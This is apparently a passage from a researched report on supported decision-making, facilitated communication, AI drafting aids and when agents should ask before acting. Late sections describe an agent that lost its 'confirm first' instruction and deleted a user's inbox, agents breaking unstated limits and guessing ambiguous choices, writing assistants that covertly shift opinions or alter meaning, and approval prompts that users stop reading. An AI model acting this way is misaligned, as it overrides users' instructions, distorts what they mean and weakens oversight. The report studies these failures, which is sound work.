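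The surveys have the same gap. Queensland's Public Trustee, which manages money for people under court or tribunal orders, trained its staff in an adapted version of the framework. Bigby, Douglas and Smith (2021), in *Considering Human Rights in Decision Making*, asked staff how often they used various ways of supporting a decision. Of the 164 who took part, only 29 completed this questionnaire both before and after training. The researchers had predicted changes on 19 items, and answers moved in the hoped-for direction on 12 of them. For example, staff said they made far fewer spur-of-the-moment decisions. They also said they relied more on what the client wanted, but the average answer to that item was still slightly below "often" after training.

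Staff who have just been taught how they should work also know which answers are expected of them. The evaluators had planned to interview clients but dropped this because of delays linked to COVID-19. The Public Trustee paid for the evaluation, and two of the evaluators had created the framework.

In *Decision-making support*, Koritsas (2022) tested an online course of 60 to 80 minutes, based on separate training materials. Ninety-nine disability support workers reported more knowledge, more confidence and better attitudes immediately afterwards, and the 36 who answered again two months later had kept these gains. The median attitude score rose only modestly, from 33 to 36 out of 50. Workers most often named service providers and other supporters as obstacles to supporting decisions, followed by the person's family, and training individual workers does little to remove these obstacles.

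### How supporters steer

Most of the supporters in these studies believed that people with disabilities should make their own decisions, but many of them steered those decisions anyway. *Providing support for decision making to adults with intellectual disability* (Bigby, Whiteside and Douglas, 2017) gives the fullest account, based on interviews with 11 parents and 12 disability workers in the state of Victoria.

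Supporters did much of their steering by choosing which options to present. One parent spoke of "curating" suitable ones. This is often helpful, since few people want to hear about 40 different day programmes, but the person cannot choose something the supporter has left out. Some workers complained that families kept intimate relationships out of the discussion altogether. Koritsas notes that in the Capital Territory pilot, families sometimes limited the options that paid staff could offer, and some staff felt too intimidated to object.

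Framing was subtler. One couple's daughter wanted to go to Bali, but they felt sure she would hate it because she disliked heat, beaches, animals and spicy food. Her mother told her the trip would include a monkey forest, an elephant, the beach and a lot of spicy meals. The daughter decided not to go, as her parents had expected. Nothing in the description was false, and it may have saved her a miserable fortnight, but she had no way of knowing that her mother had picked out the things she liked least.

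Supporters also delayed requests without refusing them. When a 32-year-old woman and her fiancé asked when they could marry, her mother suggested waiting until the daughter was 50. Another mother told her daughter that she could leave home once she had learned to cook, budget and pay bills, though many people who live alone would not meet that standard.

The parents in these stories steered decisions knowingly, but other supporters did so without meaning to. One worker found that a man he supported had switched to the coffee the worker drank. Another avoided praising decisions, because people can tell from an enthusiastic "fantastic" that they have pleased their supporter. Closeness helps a supporter understand someone, but it also makes that person easier to lead. In the study of trained parents, a mother said that her son loved her more than anyone, so he picked up her view of almost everything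 and she could hardly separate his intentions from hers.

Workers tried harder than parents to stay neutral, but both groups overrode the people they supported when they feared serious harm. One mother understandably insisted that her daughter have her pacemaker battery replaced, although the appointment clashed with a sausage sizzle at work. Bigby, Whiteside and Douglas conclude that staying neutral within such relationships is very difficult, which counts against Silvers and Francis's ideal of the helper as an artificial limb.

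Supporters described several practices that they thought reduced their influence:

- They asked an open question before offering any options.
- They looked for patterns in what the person said over several days, instead of acting on the latest answer.
- They asked people who saw the person elsewhere. One father learned from his daughter's friend that she had loved the bus and hated the beach.
- They treated each request as a new decision. Trustee staff said they no longer refused a client's request simply because it went beyond the budget.
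- They checked with the person directly. When a son told one trustee officer that his father would not understand, she asked to speak to the father anyway. He had dementia and took her for someone else, but she had found that out for herself.

These habits are promising but unproven, because none of the training evaluations counted how often supporters steered before and after training. A checklist alone may not help much. Bigby, Whiteside and Douglas cite a British study in which checklists led to poor outcomes when workers had not been trained to reflect on their own preferences.

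### Hiring and directing assistants

The evidence is stronger on practical tasks than on decisions because of an American experiment called Cash and Counseling, which began in the late 1990s in Arkansas, New Jersey and Florida. Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans with low incomes, normally paid agencies to send care workers to people who needed help with washing, dressing or cooking. The experiment randomly assigned volunteers to receive either a monthly allowance to spend on their care or the usual services.

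People with the allowance could hire a friend, a neighbour or, in most cases, a relative. They set the hours and the tasks, and could dismiss anyone who did not suit them. They could also buy equipment. A counsellor helped them write a spending plan, and a bookkeeping service could handle wages and taxes. Anyone who could not manage the allowance could have a representative do it.

Mathematica, the research organisation that evaluated the experiment, found that people who directed their own care generally had fewer unmet needs and were more satisfied with their care and their lives. They did not have more accidents or health problems. Misuse of the money was rare, but counsellors and bookkeepers checked how people spent it, so this finding does not extend to unsupervised allowances.

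A lottery decided who received the allowance, so the two groups should have been alike at the start. None of the Australian pilots offered such a comparison. The results still somewhat overstate the benefits of self-direction. Everyone had volunteered, and many probably hoped for the allowance. Agencies were short of workers and did not always deliver the care they owed, so part of the benefit came from getting help at all. Relatives often answered the survey for people who could not, and a relative might also be the representative or the paid worker. For participants with severe cognitive disabilities, the experiment shows that family-directed care can work well, but it provides less evidence about whether they themselves were in charge.

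### What could carry over to an agent

The findings about steering are the most likely to apply to AI agents, although none of these studies involved one. Whenever an agent writes a summary or a reminder, it chooses which options to present, how to frame them and when. If it picks three messages out of 60 for the man's morning brief, he will probably not think about the other 57. If it drafts a warm acceptance to his sister before asking whether he wants to go, saying no takes more work than saying yes. The agent can steer him this way without a motive, just as the worker had no motive to change anyone's coffee.

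An agent could easily copy some of the supporters' habits. It can ask an open question first, present the case for both choices, and avoid congratulating the user on picking one. It can also wait for an answer, which human supporters don't always have time to do. One mother in the training study admitted that she sometimes chose for her daughter because the alternative was to sit for an hour hearing "I don't know", and group-home staff in New South Wales said their timetables left too little time.

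Cash and Counseling may be a sensible model for dividing work with an agent. People could leave payroll and taxes to a bookkeeper and still choose who came into their bathroom. An agent could take on the same kind of paperwork, though even that calls for some caution. Chantelle learned what things cost at the chemist only when she began paying for them herself. An agent that settles every bill could hide prices as the trustee's tab had done, unless it regularly shows the user how much they are spending and on what.

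People who got little from a well-made booklet are also unlikely to get much from an agent's help pages. They may need someone to sit with them while they set the agent up, and again when something changes.

Other findings depend on having a person there. One parent thought a new support worker might need six good months to get to know her son. An agent could read his email in an afternoon, but it will not see, for example, a woman hesitate before taking her father's hand. Much of the support for people who do not use words consists of noticing such things. The La Trobe principle of commitment also depends on a relationship.

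Agents appeal most to people who have nobody to support them, and the pilots repeatedly failed to find supporters for these people. An agent would be available immediately, but it would have less success where other people were the obstacle. Human supporters already had trouble getting services and families to listen, and a trustee or care manager has even less reason to defer to software. Chantelle got control of her chemist bill after two people met with her and the trustee to arrange it.

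## Who is the author when a helper or a machine writes the message?

A relative who suspects that a supporter is steering someone's decision can usually ask the person directly. Facilitated communication makes that much harder. In this technique, a disabled person who speaks little or not at all types while a helper, called a facilitator, supports their hand, wrist, arm or shoulder. Rosemary Crossley, a teacher, devised it for people with autism, cerebral palsy and similar conditions, and it became popular in the 1990s. People who had never spoken seemed to be typing sentences and even long reports.

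The author of a message can be whoever chose its words or whoever supplied its content, meaning the information, request or refusal it conveys. If a manager asks a secretary to turn down an invitation politely, the refusal is the manager's even though the secretary wrote every word. Facilitators usually say they supply neither the words nor the content. People who use AI agents openly let the agent choose the words, so the doubt is about who supplied the content.

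### The message-passing test

Researchers can check who supplied the content by giving the disabled person information that the facilitator lacks. They might show the person a picture of a key while the facilitator is out of the room, then ask the pair to type what the picture showed. If they type "key", the disabled person must have supplied the word.

A stricter version shows the person and the facilitator different pictures without telling either what the other saw. If the person saw a key, the facilitator saw a cup and the typed message is "cup", the facilitator wrote it. In 1993, Wheeler and colleagues similarly played separate questions to the person and the facilitator through headphones. The typed answers matched the questions the facilitators had heard.

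In *Facilitated communication and authorship* (2014), Schlosser and colleagues reviewed the evidence on behalf of the International Society for Augmentative and Alternative Communication. They judged authorship only from experiments that controlled what each person knew, and found "unequivocal evidence for facilitator control". They concluded that facilitators write the messages and that the technique has no validity. Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues updated the search in *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence* (2018) and found 18 relevant papers but no new experiment on authorship. Fifteen of the papers were commentaries, all but one of them critical.

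The other three were qualitative studies that supported the technique, partly through interviews with people who used it. Such interviews cannot establish who wrote the messages, because the person answers through a facilitator. If someone types "yes, these are my own words", the authorship of that answer is as doubtful as the rest. Hemsley and colleagues list false allegations of sexual abuse among the technique's known harms, and at least 19 professional and advocacy organisations have warned against it.

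### How a helper can write without noticing

Hundreds of facilitators have reported a strong impression that the disabled person was doing the writing, and they were probably not all lying. In *Clever Hands*, Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow (2003) ran five experiments to find out how someone could honestly make this mistake. All five used yes/no questions, some easy, such as whether a triangle has three sides, and some hard, such as whether Alfred Hitchcock ate meat.

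| Experiment | Participants | Task | Easy questions right | Influence credited to partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 students | Answer at random | 82% | No partner |
| 2 | 60 students | Answer at random, some with a chance of a $50 prize | 65% | No partner |
| 3 | 19 students | Sense the answers in a partner's fingers | 87% | 36% |
| 4 | 66 students | The same, after a film for or against facilitated communication | 82% | 41% after the favourable film, 24% after the critical one |
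| 5 | 70 students | Sense a partner's answers, with or without touch | 93% | 43% with touch, 32% without |

Someone who answers at random should get half the questions right. Participants came close to that on the hard questions, averaging between 51% and 60%, but on the easy ones they could not avoid using what they knew. The prize in the second experiment did not help them answer more randomly, and only made them overestimate how random their answers had been.

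The last three experiments added a partner. In the third, the participant rested two fingers on the "yes" and "no" keys, and the partner placed two fingers on top. The researchers told the participant to press whichever key the partner seemed to want, and not to answer the questions themselves. The partner was secretly working for the researchers and heard only numbers and a prompt to answer, not the questions. The partner therefore had no influence on the answers, but every participant in that experiment credited the partner with some.

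Participants' accuracy was almost unrelated to how much credit they gave the partner. The critical film lowered the credit but left the number of correct answers unchanged. A sceptical facilitator might therefore still write the messages, and a facilitator's sincerity is no evidence that the disabled person wrote them. However, the participants were students pressing two keys, not experienced facilitators helping someone type sentences. The experiments explain how facilitators could be mistaken, but the evidence that they were comes from the message-passing tests.

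### What defenders of the technique reply

Heyworth, Chan and Lawson (2022) call on researchers to reopen the question in *Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication*. They argue that message-passing tests reduce communication to the transfer of facts, and that unfamiliar test conditions cause anxiety and sensory overload, which can stop an autistic person from performing. They also accuse researchers of presuming that people who don't speak have nothing to say. They set more than 100 favourable peer-reviewed papers against about 40 unfavourable quantitative studies, and cite the testimony of people who started with a facilitator and now type independently.

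Stress could stop someone from naming a key, but it does not explain why the message would name a cup that only the facilitator had seen. The complaint about test conditions is a good reason to test people at home, over several weeks, with a facilitator they know and questions they care about. Tests like these can still keep the answer from the facilitator. A failed test shows that the message came from someone else. Heyworth and her co-authors are also right that it does not show that the person has no thoughts, and the person may still have plenty to say by another route.

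Some of the newer evidence they cite concerns movement. In one study, cameras tracked the eyes of nine non-speaking autistic people as they pointed to letters on a board with a trained partner present, and the researchers concluded that the nine were choosing the letters themselves. In another, sensors showed the typist's finger moving towards a key before the facilitator's did. These results suggest that the typist takes an active part, but gaze and finger timing don't show who knew the answer. Typing without any helper is much better evidence that the person is the author, though only of what they type that way.

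Writing style may also help show who the author is. Nicoli, Pavon and colleagues (2023), in *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text*, analysed about 565,000 words typed by 17 people at two Italian centres. They first compared people who had all worked with the same facilitator. Software split each person's writing in two, then tried to match the halves by how often common words and three-letter sequences appeared. It nearly always matched them correctly, which should not happen if the facilitator's style was the only one present.

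They then took ten people who had each worked with several facilitators. These texts grouped mainly by facilitator, but traces of the typist's style remained. On a scale from 0 (identical in style) to 2 (as different as possible), texts by the same typist with different facilitators averaged 0.89. Texts by different typists with the same facilitator also averaged 0.89, excluding typists whose styles were already alike. Texts that shared neither typist nor facilitator averaged 1.10.

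Nicoli and colleagues call the texts co-authored, but only in style, and say their method cannot show whose thoughts the texts express. A facilitator may unintentionally write differently for each person. If the staff at a centre all think of one woman as poetic, several of them may produce poetic sentences while holding her arm. The woman might also nudge the typing towards certain letters, which could affect the statistics even if she didn't choose what the sentence said.

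### Communication aids that suggest the words

Many people who cannot speak use a device that reads aloud or displays what they type without anyone touching them. They are plainly the authors, but they produce only about 12 to 18 words a minute, while speech runs at 125 to 185, so a conversation has often moved on before they finish. Language models can help by predicting the rest of a sentence or suggesting a whole one.

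Tobias Weinberg, a researcher at Cornell Tech, lost his speech at 15 and has used communication aids ever since. *Why So Serious?* (Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues, 2024) studied jokes, which depend on timing. Five users of communication aids tried four designs in staged conversations. One design let users pick out the remarks they wanted to joke about, and participants rated it best at matching what they meant. The simplest design offered a joke based on the last few sentences, and users could take it, edit it or ask for another. Two participants liked it best, although it gave them the least control.

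When one woman was asked what she thought of pineapple on pizza, she gave an answer written by the software, that it was like a "funky dance party in your mouth". The model had no information about her taste. She later said of the software, "It matched my intentions and also influenced it". Another participant asked for new suggestions at least 24 times, used three after editing them, and otherwise typed their own jokes. Weinberg and colleagues conclude that users will give up some control over wording when timing is critical, whereas earlier studies without time pressure had found users reluctant to do so. An email can usually wait an hour, so the man with the inbox has less reason to give up that control.

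One possible solution is to train a model on the user's own messages. Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues (2026) tried this in *I, Robot?*, with Weinberg as the only participant. For seven months he saved nearly everything he typed in face-to-face conversation, a total of 19,764 messages. The team trained a model on most of them, and he used it every day for three months in 2025.

He composed 6,564 messages in that time and accepted suggestions in 153 of them, or about 2%. Some suggestions were very good. The model switched between English and Argentine Spanish as he does, and it explained to a colleague what a knish is in words he might have used. Once, when he was describing a study, the model suggested that the study's author had "later analyzed the themes in the responses". He hadn't planned to say this, but he accepted it because it was accurate, much as people do when a friend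 finishes their sentence.

The training data also missed part of how he normally wrote. Knowing that the app was recording, he swore less, made fewer dark jokes, and went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour. A filter then removed another 269 messages, so the model learned from writing that was more restrained than usual. It also repeated personal details in the wrong company, such as his religious background when he was introducing himself to an academic. Friends who read his screen as he typed could see suggestions he had not accepted. One told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me."

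This is the experience of one man who helped build the app, reads easily and has no cognitive impairment. Someone with a memory problem might find it harder to notice that a fluent suggestion has replaced what they were about to say.

Choosing the words is only part of having a voice. Weinberg, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and My Voice*, distinguish a person's wording from how their speech sounds, including accent and rhythm. They surveyed 53 users of communication aids in eight countries and interviewed six. Most survey respondents thought their device's voice worked adequately, but most also found it hard to personalise. Non-binary, transgender and non-US-born respondents were less likely to feel that their device's voice matched who they were.

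Weinberg had spent months refining a synthetic voice with an Argentine accent. Then ElevenLabs, the company behind it, updated its model, and the voice began to change accent mid-sentence. He still chose every word, but the update had changed how he sounded. A company that updates the model behind an agent could change the tone of a user's letters in the same way.

### When a draft changes the message

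Unlike those suggestions, the ones in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) were designed to push an opinion. The researchers asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant changed the opinions people expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

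Williams-Ceci, Jakesch, Naaman and colleagues followed this up with two experiments involving 2,582 people, published in March 2026. Participants wrote about social issues while an assistant suggested biased ways to complete their sentences. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that the issues included the death penalty and whether felons should be able to vote. Participants' views moved towards the assistant's position, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*.

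Autocomplete suggestions shifted users' opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, and most users did not notice. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. Warnings about the bias did not reduce the shift. People can therefore type every word of a message themselves and still take part of its opinion from the software.

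These biases were strong and deliberate, and views on the death penalty are very different from a reply to a party invitation. But ordinary assistants can change a message too. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a chatbot as they liked. About half of the 55 relied on it heavily. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than among people without a chatbot. The heavy users also said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but were just as satisfied with them.

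The heavy users chose to rely on the chatbot, and people with no firm opinion may have been more inclined to do so, which weakens the finding about neutral essays. A second part of the study avoids this problem by starting from finished drafts. The researchers had three language models edit 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". A model instructed to correct only the grammar dropped "perhaps" and implied that America would be ready later, writing that it would not be ready "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages". Edits that were supposed to be minimal also removed between 31% and 56% of the pronouns, including many uses of "I".

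The models were small and cheap, and better ones may stay closer to the original. But the heavy users' satisfaction is a warning for anyone who plans to rely on users' approval of drafts, because people can be pleased with a text that they say does not sound like them.

None of these experiments studied people who delegate their letters because of autism, dyslexia or ADHD, so applying the results to them takes some inference. Abdulhai and colleagues cite research in which students who struggled with writing were more likely to adopt AI text wholesale, while those who enjoyed writing tended to add their own thinking. If that holds more widely, the people who benefit most from AI drafting will also pass on the most of what the model adds. A dyslexic woman may know exactly what she wants to tell her landlord but not spot a changed condition in a long paragraph. Someone with ADHD may read the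 first line, feel relieved that the letter exists and send it. An autistic man may want a blunt email to stay blunt, and an assistant that softens it has changed what he said. But without help, any of them may never send the letter, which would silence them more than a clumsy draft would.

### What recipients are owed

The people who receive these messages also have an interest in who wrote them. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) treats distortion as a change in how readers see the writer and the writer's opinions, rather than a change in the text. A benefits officer who reads a fluent four-page letter might reasonably conclude that the claimant can handle paperwork, when difficulty with paperwork is the reason for the claim.

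Academic peer review shows what can go wrong when readers do not know whether a person or AI wrote a text. Conferences rely on scientists to give their own expert opinions of each other's papers. One large machine learning conference barred reviewers from using AI to generate their reviews for 2026, but detection software classified 21% of the 75,000 reviews submitted under scientists' names as AI-generated, though such software makes some mistakes. In a sample of these reviews, Abdulhai and colleagues found that the AI-generated ones gave scores one point higher on average and paid less attention to whether the research was clear or important.

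Labelling every message that AI helped to write would be simple, but it would burden some people more than others. Valencia and colleagues found that users of communication aids worried about seeming incapable or unwilling to make an effort if they relied on AI text. For the man with the inbox, a label on each email might amount to telling strangers about his brain injury. Leaving the choice to writers is also a problem. Draxler and colleagues found that people often do not feel they own AI-generated text but still present themselves as its author. The UChicago Data Science Institute's *Who gets hired, paid and liked* describes the question of when writers should disclose their use of AI as "more contested than it might seem".

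It seems fairer to tie disclosure to what the recipient is relying on. If the man has read a reply to his sister, understood it and agreed with it, it is his reply, and he need not explain how he produced it. If the agent answered before he had seen the invitation, she should be able to tell. Otherwise she may take "I'd love to come" as a promise, cook for him and be hurt when he knows nothing about it. A claimant usually has to declare that the answers on a benefit form are true, so he needs to know what they are before the agent submits them in his name. If someone asks whether they are dealing with a person, the agent should tell the truth.

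Recipients also have some claim to privacy. His sister may have written about her divorce in an email about the party, and she did not agree to share that with a software company. If the service allows it, he could at least keep her messages out of training data for models.

### A message-passing test for an agent

Users and supporters could adapt the message-passing test to check whether an agent passes on what the user wants. The version proposed below, which nobody has yet validated, gives the user's side a preference that the agent cannot know in advance, then checks whether that preference appears in the message the agent sends.

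Suppose the man would rather have his sister to lunch at his flat on Sunday than go to her party on Saturday. There is no record of this in his email or calendar.

1. **Record the preference.** Before he opens the agent, he tells a friend what he wants. The friend writes it down on paper, where the agent cannot read it.
2. **Find out what the agent would guess.** The friend has the agent draft a reply ten times from the invitation and his accounts alone, without sending any of them. If Sunday lunch appears in several drafts, the preference was too easy to guess and they need another.
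3. **Let him use the agent as usual.** The friend deletes the practice drafts and starts a fresh session, so that neither he nor the agent has them to work from. The friend then stays out of it and doesn't remind him what he said.
4. **Compare the sent message with the paper.** His satisfaction with the message does not count towards the result, since people can be satisfied with a text that has lost their point.

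The message "Saturday's too much for me, but come for lunch on Sunday" conveys his preference, whoever chose the words, while "Thanks, I'd love to come" does not. "Sorry, I can't make it, but let's catch up soon" conveys his refusal but leaves out the invitation, so his sister could easily think he is still angry about Easter.

His calendar also makes this a stricter test, like the one with two pictures. It shows that he is free on Saturday, which is a reason to accept. If the agent accepts, the friend can see that it followed the calendar rather than him.

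One success could be luck, so they should repeat the test with different kinds of preference, such as a refusal, a condition, an awkward request and a joke. He should know that they are testing the agent, not him, and that he can stop whenever he likes. He may have changed his mind between talking to the friend and using the agent, so the friend should ask him before counting a failure.

It is easier to trace a person's influence on a message when the helper is an AI agent than when it is a human facilitator. Software can keep a log of what the agent read, what the user told it and what each draft said. If a user wanted a letter to mention Sunday lunch and it doesn't, the log can help him find out whether the agent never asked what he wanted, he forgot to mention lunch, or he typed it and the agent edited it out. Each of these problems needs a different remedy. The user can also run the task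 again without his instruction, which nobody can do with a facilitator. If the letters come out much the same, his instruction made little difference. One rerun is not enough, because a language model can give different answers to the same request, and the results may no longer apply once the company updates the model.

The two cases also differ in what counts as a failure. A facilitator is supposed to add nothing, so any content from the facilitator discredits the message. But the man has asked his agent to use some discretion. If it correctly infers from old emails that he prefers morning trains, it has done its job, even though he didn't say so this time. So the test is most useful for the few details in a message that he would mind the agent getting wrong.

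He can also speak, so the friend can ask him what he wanted. Many people who use facilitated communication have no independent way to answer, and an agent that wrote on their behalf would raise the original problem again. They would need a reliable way to indicate a preference without the agent, such as choosing between two pictures, before anyone could check whether the agent had passed it on.

A log cannot show where the man's preference came from. Weinberg and colleagues could count the words he accepted from his model, but in the experiments on biased suggestions, people who accepted no words still changed their views. If he sees a cheerful acceptance on the screen before he has thought about Saturday, he may decide that he wants to go, and the log will show that he agreed. He therefore tells his friend what he wants before he opens the agent.

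## When should an agent act, and when should it stop and ask?

An agent has to ask the man what he wants before it can pass on his invitation to Sunday lunch. But if it also asks him about the other 59 messages, he will be dealing with his whole inbox again. The agent therefore needs a way to tell when a question is worth interrupting him for.

### How Morae decides when to pause

Morae is a browser agent for people who are blind or have low vision. Peng, Li and colleagues (2025, *Morae*) built it after a field study in which an ordinary agent often made choices that blind users never knew existed. In their main example, a user asks an ordinary agent to add the cheapest sweetened sparkling water to a shopping basket. Several flavours share the lowest price, and the agent picks one without mentioning the rest.

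At every step, Morae's language model considers the request, the web page and what the agent has done so far. It then works through four stages:

1. **Do the critical steps.** Some steps have to come before any sensible question. Until the agent has sorted the waters by price, it can't know that there is a tie.
2. **Test for ambiguity.** The model writes questions for itself, such as whether several products fit the request or whether the user left out something the page requires. It can answer "yes", "no", "unanswerable" or "not important". A single "yes" counts as an ambiguity.
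3. **Gather missing details.** If there is an ambiguity but the agent has recorded only the prices, it collects the flavours and ratings before it asks.
4. **Ask or proceed.** The agent plays a sound, pauses and creates a short form with labelled options that a screen reader can read aloud. If it finds no ambiguity, it carries on.

Peng and colleagues compared this method with simpler ones that also used GPT-4o. When they only told the agent to pause if the user's preference was unclear, it made 19% of the pauses it should have. Testing for ambiguity at every step raised the share to 58%, but the agent often stopped before it knew enough to ask a useful question. Putting the critical steps first raised the share to 70%.

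### What pausing gained and cost

The main comparison was with Operator, OpenAI's browser agent at the time. Peng and colleagues ran both agents on 256 tasks across 20 websites and applications. Half the tasks needed a pause.

| | Morae | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Success where a pause was needed | 65.6% | 50.8% |
| Success where no pause was needed | 44.8% | 55.5% |
| Success on all tasks | 55.2% | 53.1% |
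| Share of needed pauses made | 69.8% | 59.1% |
| Share of pauses that were correct | 59.7% | 58.7% |

In the first row, success means stopping at exactly the step where human annotators thought the agent should ask, whether or not it would have finished the task afterwards. In the second row, success means completing the whole task without stopping.

Morae's small overall lead depends on the even split between tasks that needed a pause and tasks that didn't. On these figures, it would beat Operator only if more than about 42% of tasks needed one. In the field study, about 32% of workable requests were ambiguous. With that mix, Operator would have scored about 54% and Morae about 51%.

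Pausing explains only part of Morae's lower score on unambiguous tasks. Four in ten of its pauses were wrong, so it did interrupt people needlessly. But OpenAI had trained Operator specifically to use web pages, while Morae relied on a general model. Even the simplest version of Morae, which seldom paused, completed only 33.1% of the unambiguous tasks. The scoring also counts a needless question and a wrong purchase as equal failures, though answering a question takes a few seconds and returning a purchase may take a trip to the post office.

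Ten blind or low-vision people then did nine tasks in a shop, a calendar and a document editor, using Morae, Operator and TaxyAI, the open-source agent on which Morae is based. With Morae, they made an average of 4.0 choices that matched their preferences, compared with 3.0 with Operator. They also completed more tasks with Morae than with Operator (5.5 compared with 3.9), but took longer (129 seconds compared with 87). All ten preferred Morae.

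The extra 42 seconds seem worth it to get what one wanted. But Morae also confirmed each action with a sound, while Operator showed its work as a stream of screenshots that a screen reader could not read. Some of Morae's advantage came from being accessible, and the study can't separate this from the effect of the pauses. The researchers also tested a tool they had built themselves, in a single two-hour session. One participant said fewer pauses would be fine but thought that others might want more.

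### Newer agents still guess

Operator and GPT-4o are now well out of date. Later models are much more capable, but they still have difficulty deciding when to ask.

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 516 everyday tasks in nine simulated apps. Some requests left out a detail, such as which of several shirts to return. Others were impossible as stated, for example because the larger size was out of stock, or needed the user's approval, for example because the price had gone up. A language model that had been given the missing facts played the user. The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded at 48.6% of the tasks. An agent using GPT-5.5 managed 41.8%, but this rose to 78.1% when the researchers gave it all the user's answers at the start. It could do most of the tasks but failed many because it did not get the information it needed from the user.

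Asking more questions did not reliably help. When agents failed, they had asked only 37% to 40% of the necessary questions, and more than half of the questions they asked were unnecessary. Stronger models have come out since this test in July.

An agent can also get the right result by guessing. *EgoUseBench* (2026), a November test of agents that use websites, included a set of 28 tasks with ambiguous requests. The model Terra picked the right item in 23 of them, but in 20 of those, at least two items still fitted the request when it chose. A user who saw only the results would think the agent had understood the request, and might let it place the next order unsupervised.

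Agents are especially unlikely to ask about limits that nobody has mentioned. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computing and office tasks and removed or blurred one kind of information at a time. They did 20,160 runs, using five models in four software harnesses. With full instructions, agents completed 77.0% of tasks and nearly always respected the limits. When the researchers left the limits out, agents completed 77.5% but broke at least one of the intended limits every time.

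That result is partly built into the test, since an agent can hardly obey a rule it has never seen, but the agents could have asked and seldom did. Huang and colleagues estimated that if someone had answered the questions agents did ask, success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% where the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% where the limits were missing. This makes sense because an agent soon gets stuck without a goal but can carry on without knowing its limits. The man's agent is therefore more likely to ask which form he means than whether it may read his hospital letters to fill it in.

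A sensible helper would ask more often as the stakes rose. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a study of agents that manage software systems, found that these agents barely took account of how much damage an action could do. It advises users to name exactly what they want changed, because agents cope worst with an unclear target. The man, for example, would name the company and the contract when asking the agent to cancel his boiler cover.

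### What people want to hand over

An agent that already knows a user's preferences can ask fewer questions. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, note that preferences people state directly are informative but sparse, so developers often have agents infer the rest from behaviour. Those inferences might tell an agent which train seat someone likes, but they are less helpful for deciding whether that person wants an agent to book the train at all.

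In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each person considered nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, and said how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. Overall, 15% of answers were "the entire amount" and 16% were "none". People were most willing to delegate travel and communication, and least willing to delegate mental health and emotional support, where 32% of answers were "none". They were divided on personal finance, with 17% wanting to delegate the whole task and 19% none of it.

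People wanted to delegate more if they trusted the AI more or expected to save money, and less if they worried that their lives would become less fulfilling. Concern about privacy made no clear difference after controlling for other factors.

Many respondents described arrangements between doing a task themselves and handing it over completely. One wanted an agent to find times for an appointment but "ask for my approval before confirming". Another would let an agent cancel a subscription as long as it provided proof afterwards. A single setting would not suit both, because only the first respondent asked to approve the action beforehand.

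Wheeler and colleagues call this pattern a preference for "bounded autonomy". But only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly asked for review, approval or the final say, while 66% asked the AI to help or work alongside the person. The scenarios were hypothetical, and 88% of respondents considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about AI. The survey did not focus on people who find planning or paperwork difficult, who might be more willing to hand over tasks or more afraid to.

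### Written rules and a vanishing instruction

AI companies have published principles on when their models should ask for confirmation. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude asks the model to take special care before destructive actions, because that is when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. It also encourages Claude to keep its choices reversible during long tasks so it doesn't have to keep waiting for a person. OpenAI's Model Spec asks the company's models to stay within the scope the user has agreed to, prefer actions with few or reversible side effects, and check with the user where appropriate.

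Both companies thus leave much of the decision to the model's judgement. Their products add firmer rules for particular actions, such as payments. Users can also give their own instructions, but the agent may not follow them.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to confirm before acting. It had worked on a small test inbox, but this time it started deleting her messages without asking. According to *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026), she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

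Her real inbox was much larger. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, Yue said the agent had lost her instruction during "context compaction", in which the software shortens the record of a long session to make room for more. The database describes an attempt to delete her emails, but Kate Crawford, a researcher quoted by Ahmed, said the agent had deleted the entire inbox. In a screenshot described in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the agent wrote that it had broken the rule and would not do so again.

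The case rests largely on Yue's own posts, but the problem is general. "Ask me first" was a sentence in the agent's working text, and the agent could still delete messages once that sentence was gone. If the agent had not had permission to delete mail from her account, it could not have done so even after losing the instruction. Someone with a memory problem has even more reason to want such a limit, because they may also forget what they told the agent.

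### How approval becomes a habit

A confirmation request that always appears can still fail if people stop reading it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its tool for programmers, approve 97% of permission requests. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless.

Anthropic also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

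Anthropic was using these results to argue for a product change. The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects, but that would explain carelessness from the start better than why they became less careful over time. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly described clicking through familiar requests and skipping checks when short of time.

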